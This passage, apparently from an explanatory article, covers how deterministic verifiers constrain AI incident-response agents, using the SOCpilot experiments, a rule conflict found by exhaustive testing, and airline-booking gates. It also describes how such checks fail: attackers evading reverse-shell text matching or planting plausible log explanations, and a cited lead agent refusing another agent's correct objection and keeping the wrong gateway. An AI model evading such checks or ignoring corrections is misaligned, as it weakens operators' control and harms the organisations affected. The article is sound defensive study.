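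Running the real model again may be difficult. Khatchadourian warns that even a recorded seed doesn't guarantee the same result, although Shah got exact replays from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. Once a provider retires a model, customers can still read the old records but can't replay the decisions. They can give the same evidence to the new model, which shows what the agent would do now but not why it isolated the computer in May. An organisation that uses an open-weight model can avoid this problem by keeping a copy.

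Privacy creates a harder trade-off, because the evidence behind a response decision may include names, messages and passwords. NovaFabric stores the text of model calls at every recording level. It removes secrets that match known patterns, but can miss passwords and most personal data. At lower recording levels, it replaces some tool results with a hash, a short code calculated from the content. An investigator can use the hash to check whether a result has changed, but can't use it in place of the result when replaying the decision.

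Chawla and Koul's tool removes sensitive values before it stores anything, which can affect a replay. If it replaced the account name "backup-admin" with a placeholder, the investigator would be replaying the decision with different evidence from what the agent saw, and the model would lose the best clue that the activity was a backup.

An organisation could keep the full record under restricted access and delete it after a set time. A month might be enough to investigate wrong isolations. But investigating wrong dismissals that surface only through a breach might require keeping private data for most of a year, and by then the provider may have retired the model.

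## What fixed rules around an agent make testable again

An organisation can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, without making the agent itself predictable, by putting a verifier between the agent and its tools. A verifier is an ordinary program that checks the agent's proposed actions against fixed rules before they run. The model still reads the alert and proposes a response, but the verifier can permit each action, remove it or add another.

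Barbieri and colleagues tested this design on real security incidents with SOCpilot. Its model proposes a list chosen from five actions, the verifier edits the list, and an analyst then reviews it. The verifier has three types of rule:

| Rule | Type | Requirement | What the verifier does if a plan breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Mandatory | Isolate the computer if the logs show a reverse shell, a command that gives an outside attacker control of it | Adds the isolation |
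| R2 | Ordering | Collect forensic evidence before restoring a computer to service | Adds the evidence collection first |
| R3 | Approval | Restore a computer only with approval | Removes the restoration |
| R4 | Approval | Isolate a computer only with approval | Removes the isolation |

Suppose a model proposes only to restore the computer, and nobody has approved this. The verifier applies the ordering rule first and adds evidence collection before the restoration. Then it applies the approval rule and removes the restoration. The analyst receives a plan to collect evidence, along with a record of both changes and the rules behind them. If the verifier applied the approval rule first, it would remove the restoration, the ordering rule would then add nothing, and the plan would be empty. So a tester also has to check the order in which the verifier applies the rules.

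The researchers also tested a simpler option: putting the rules in the model's instructions and relying on the model to follow them.

### Two hundred real incidents

The 200 incidents were closed cases from the security operations centre of one financial-sector organisation, and about three quarters involved malware or other suspicious activity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each wrote two plans per incident at temperature zero, one with the rules in the prompt and one without. Both prompts marked which actions needed approval.

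| | Plans that broke a rule | Restorations removed | Isolations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, rules not in prompt | 36% | 65 | 8 |
| Claude, rules in prompt | 87% | 173 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2, rules not in prompt | 54% | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2, rules in prompt | 47% | 89 | 9 |

The same text made Claude much worse and GPT-5.2 slightly better. Claude got worse almost entirely because it proposed more restorations. The researchers don't claim to know why, but rules about restoration may have drawn its attention to that action.

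Sampling can't easily explain the difference. The researchers repeated the whole experiment three times, and each time the verifier removed between 422 and 435 restorations and exactly 35 isolations. An organisation that relies on written instructions would therefore have to test them again with every new model, because the effect could reverse.

The verifier removed all 466 unapproved actions in the main experiment (431 restorations and 35 isolations). But these actions were less serious than "violation" suggests. The models had to answer with a list of action names, so they couldn't propose a restoration subject to approval. An analyst might have approved such a proposal. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experiment can't show how much harm they would have done.

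The analysts' own records contained no violations, but this comparison is weak because the way violations were measured meant the analysts could hardly have broken a rule. A program translated the tasks in each record into the five actions, and it inferred approvals from the type of task because the researchers had no approval logs. Analysts had isolated a computer in 191 of the 200 incidents. The verifier removed 35 isolations, the same number that the models proposed in incidents where the analysts had isolated none. The rule therefore seems, in effect, to have allowed a model to isolate a computer only if the analyst had isolated one in the same incident. None of the analysts' translated records included a restoration, so every restoration by a model counted as a violation.

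The same overlap weakens another result. The researchers report that the verifier did not reduce task coverage, the share of the analysts' actions that also appear in the model's plan. But the verifier removed only actions the analysts had not taken, so it could not have reduced coverage.

Only the approval rules applied, because no incident matched the reverse-shell rule and no model proposed a restoration without collecting evidence first. A companion paper, *From Production SIEM to Reusable Cybersecurity Artifacts* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026), notes that the four rules constrain only two of the five actions. In a separate check with 14 actions and 18 candidate rules, the verifier did add and reorder steps, but the check did not measure how often models break such rules. The experiment is good evidence that instructions in a prompt are unreliable, but not that analysts follow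 the rules better than models do.

### Checking every case

If a plan can use each of the five actions at most once, there are 326 possible plans: one empty, 5 with one action, 20 with two, 60 with three, 120 with four and 120 with all five. The rules also depend on three yes-or-no conditions: whether the logs show a reverse shell, whether someone has approved isolation, and whether someone has approved restoration. These have eight combinations, so there are 326 × 8 = 2,608 cases. At one per second, a computer would check them all in about 43 minutes.

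The rules supply the test oracle, so the tester doesn't need an expert to judge the results. For each case, a second program can check that the edited plan has no unapproved isolation or restoration, that evidence collection comes before any restoration, and that a reverse shell leads to isolation. It can also check that approved actions stay in the plan and that running the verifier again changes nothing. This meets all three conditions for full testing, since the results are repeatable, the tests cover every case and the correct output is known.

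The exhaustive test would find a conflict between two of SOCpilot's rules. If the logs show a reverse shell and nobody has approved isolation, R1 requires the isolation and R4 forbids it, so no plan can satisfy both. This happens in two of the eight combinations, or 652 of the 2,608 cases. A verifier that applies the mandatory rules first and the approval rules last would add the isolation and then remove it. None of the 200 incidents could have revealed the conflict, because none matched R1.

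The organisation must then either isolate the computer without approval or leave the attacker connected until somebody approves. SOCpilot has an alternative mode that holds an action for approval instead of removing it, so at least a person decides.

Listing every case soon becomes impractical as the number of actions grows. With 14 actions there are about 237 billion ordered plans, and checking them under all eight combinations of conditions would take about three weeks at a million checks per second. But if the code shows that each rule depends on only one or two actions, a tester only needs to test small groups of actions in every order, much as a tester can cover a rule template by trying fields in pairs and threes.

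A verifier is most useful for rare, severe errors, such as wrongly isolating a hospital's main database server. Ruling out such an error by testing the agent alone would take millions of trials. If a rule blocks any unapproved isolation of that server, it no longer matters how often the agent makes this error, and the tester has to check only a handful of cases.

### What the verifier can't see

This guarantee holds only if the verifier's list correctly identifies the database server. If the hospital replaces the server and nobody updates the list, the verifier will permit isolation of the new one. SOCpilot's data has a similar weakness because the field for how critical a computer is copies the incident's severity. A rule that protected critical computers would therefore fail to protect an important server in a minor incident.

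The three yes-or-no conditions also depend on a step that nobody can test exhaustively. To decide whether there is a reverse shell, SOCpilot looks for certain pieces of text in the commands a computer has run. If an attacker uses a different command, SOCpilot answers "no", and the verifier then applies its rules correctly to the wrong answer. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) addresses this problem more generally by limiting its formal guarantees to cases where the conditions a monitor relies on are taken as given, or to risk bounds under explicit statistical assumptions.

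Even with correct inputs, the verifier checks only whether an action is permitted, not whether it is the right decision. SOCpilot's rules apply to a type of action and an incident, not to a particular computer, so an approved isolation of the wrong computer passes. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which the lead agent isolated the wrong network gateway. A second agent identified the right one from its own records and objected, but the lead agent refused to change the target, and the final record still listed the wrong gateway. A rule that only checked whether the lead agent had permission to isolate a gateway would not have caught the mistake.

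Such mistakes may be common. *OpenSec* (2026) tests incident-response models on evidence that can include an attacker's instructions. The models took roughly two wrong containment actions for every five correct ones, and they often acted on wrong targets along with the right one.

Under an approval rule, the approver makes this judgement and may catch the mistake, but only by looking at the evidence. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) reserves human approval for its most restricted actions. Its agent can search logs freely, and it can take reversible steps, such as quarantining an inbox, after a second agent has checked the reasoning. This saves people time, but the check on reversible steps is no longer a fixed rule, so the tester has to go back to estimating error rates.

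Rules about actions also don't catch an agent's failure to act. Analysts reset administrator passwords in 191 of the SOCpilot incidents, so the four sets of plans would have included 764 resets if they had matched the analysts' decisions. The models left out 515 of them, and no rule required a reset. An empty plan breaks no approval rule, so an agent that mistakes an attack for harmless activity and does nothing would pass. Preventing wrong dismissals requires a different kind of rule, such as the fixed policy in Canale's simulation that sent rare and severe signals to analysts before the model could close them.

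### Rules that block the wrong actions

SOCpilot stops after producing a plan, but Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested fixed rules on agents whose actions took effect in a simulated airline booking system. The system carried out any correctly formatted request, even one the airline's policy forbade. Without extra rules, 78% of GPT-4o-mini's observed failures left the database in the wrong state with no error message.

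The researchers added four checks, called gates. Each reads the proposed change and the current database, then allows or rejects the change. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same when the researchers repeated the test with different random seeds. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test and treat the result as suggestive.

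In one task, a customer gave false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbade. Versions with the gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, while those without succeeded at most once in 16. The cancellation gate checked the booking rather than the customer's claims. A verifier could similarly protect a response agent from an attacker who writes plausible explanations into the logs, as long as the attacker can't also change the records the verifier reads.

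But some gates were much better than others. The researchers compared each rejected action with the correct solution to the task, and included a fifth gate that they later left out:

| What the gate checked | Rejections | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the customer could cancel | 161 | 0 |
| Whether the agent had read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 40 |
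| Rules for basic economy tickets | 18 | 3 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

The baggage gate was just as deterministic as the cancellation gate, but 95% of its rejections were wrong. Testing it on every possible input might not have revealed this. If an engineer misreads a policy and bases both the rule and the expected results on that misreading, the rule will pass every test. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which also uses fixed rules to control agents, recommends having independent authors write scenarios, testing every rule, and deliberately changing the rules to see whether the tests fail. A security team could also replay past incidents and have analysts review the actions that a new rule would have blocked.

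Reddy and colleagues' approach works only for rules that a program can check against the current data. A program can check "Don't isolate this server without approval", but not "Isolate a computer only if the evidence is convincing". An organisation can replace the second rule with a checkable one, such as a minimum number of alerts, but the program then enforces that number, which may be a poor measure of how convincing the evidence is.

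A correct rejection doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In one airline task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five runs because it never found a permitted alternative. An agent that isn't allowed to isolate a server might likewise keep asking while an attacker copies files from it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent write a structured plan, which a program formally checks before the agent uses any tools. If the system later blocks an action, the checked plan guides the agent towards another step. On several benchmarks, this design had 1.7 times the average success rate of the best alternatives and broke none of the specified policies.

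### The same rule everywhere

A vendor that supplies a verifier to many customers will probably want to supply its rules too. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a central store of rules that can apply to many kinds of agent at once. An administrator can change a rule there without changing any agent's model, prompt or code, which makes it as easy to give every agent a bad rule as to correct one. The rule file is a content update, and it can fail in the same way as Channel File 291.

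Cloudflare, which protects websites by filtering their traffic through fixed rules, had such a failure on December 5, 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). To turn off an internal testing tool, engineers used an emergency switch that disables a rule. They had used the switch before, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The program correctly skipped that action, then failed when it tried to read the missing result. The change reached all of Cloudflare's servers within seconds, and for about 25 minutes the failure affected customers who accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled.

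The faulty code had gone unnoticed for years. Cloudflare mentions four kinds of rule action in its account, which makes eight combinations with the emergency switch on or off. Testing each combination once would probably have exposed the fault, just as testing each of the 21 fields in CrowdStrike's template once would probably have exposed the fault there.

Google had a similar failure in June 2025. According to the company's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), Google had released new code for its policy checks one region at a time, but the rollout never tested the faulty part, which ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived. A later entry with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the checking program in every region. Cloudflare has since decided to release configuration changes gradually, as it already does with software.

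In the running example, the possible damage depends on what the verifier can do. Suppose the vendor settles the conflict between R1 and R4 with a rule that the verifier isolates a computer without approval when the logs show a reverse shell. A popular program then ships a new version that runs a harmless command containing the text the rule looks for. As in the FIXED case, the verifier isolates computers at all 1,000 organisations, including those where the agent had correctly decided to leave the computer connected. Without this rule, the CONCENTRATED agent would have isolated computers at about 500.

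A verifier that can only remove actions can't cause this failure. Its worst mistake is to block isolations an organisation needs, which lets real attacks continue. A staged rollout might miss that mistake, because the first organisations to receive the rule may have no attack that week. The exhaustive test would catch it before release, because it checks that approved isolations stay in the plan.

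The vendor also has to decide what happens if the verifier crashes. Reddy and colleagues' gates let the action through, so a rule file that crashed the verifier would remove the protection from every agent that received it, possibly without anyone noticing. If a crash blocks every action instead, those agents can't isolate a computer until the vendor repairs the file. The vendor could choose differently for each action, for example by letting the agent isolate ordinary laptops during a crash but not the hospital's database server. This would require a second, simpler check that still works when the verifier doesn't.
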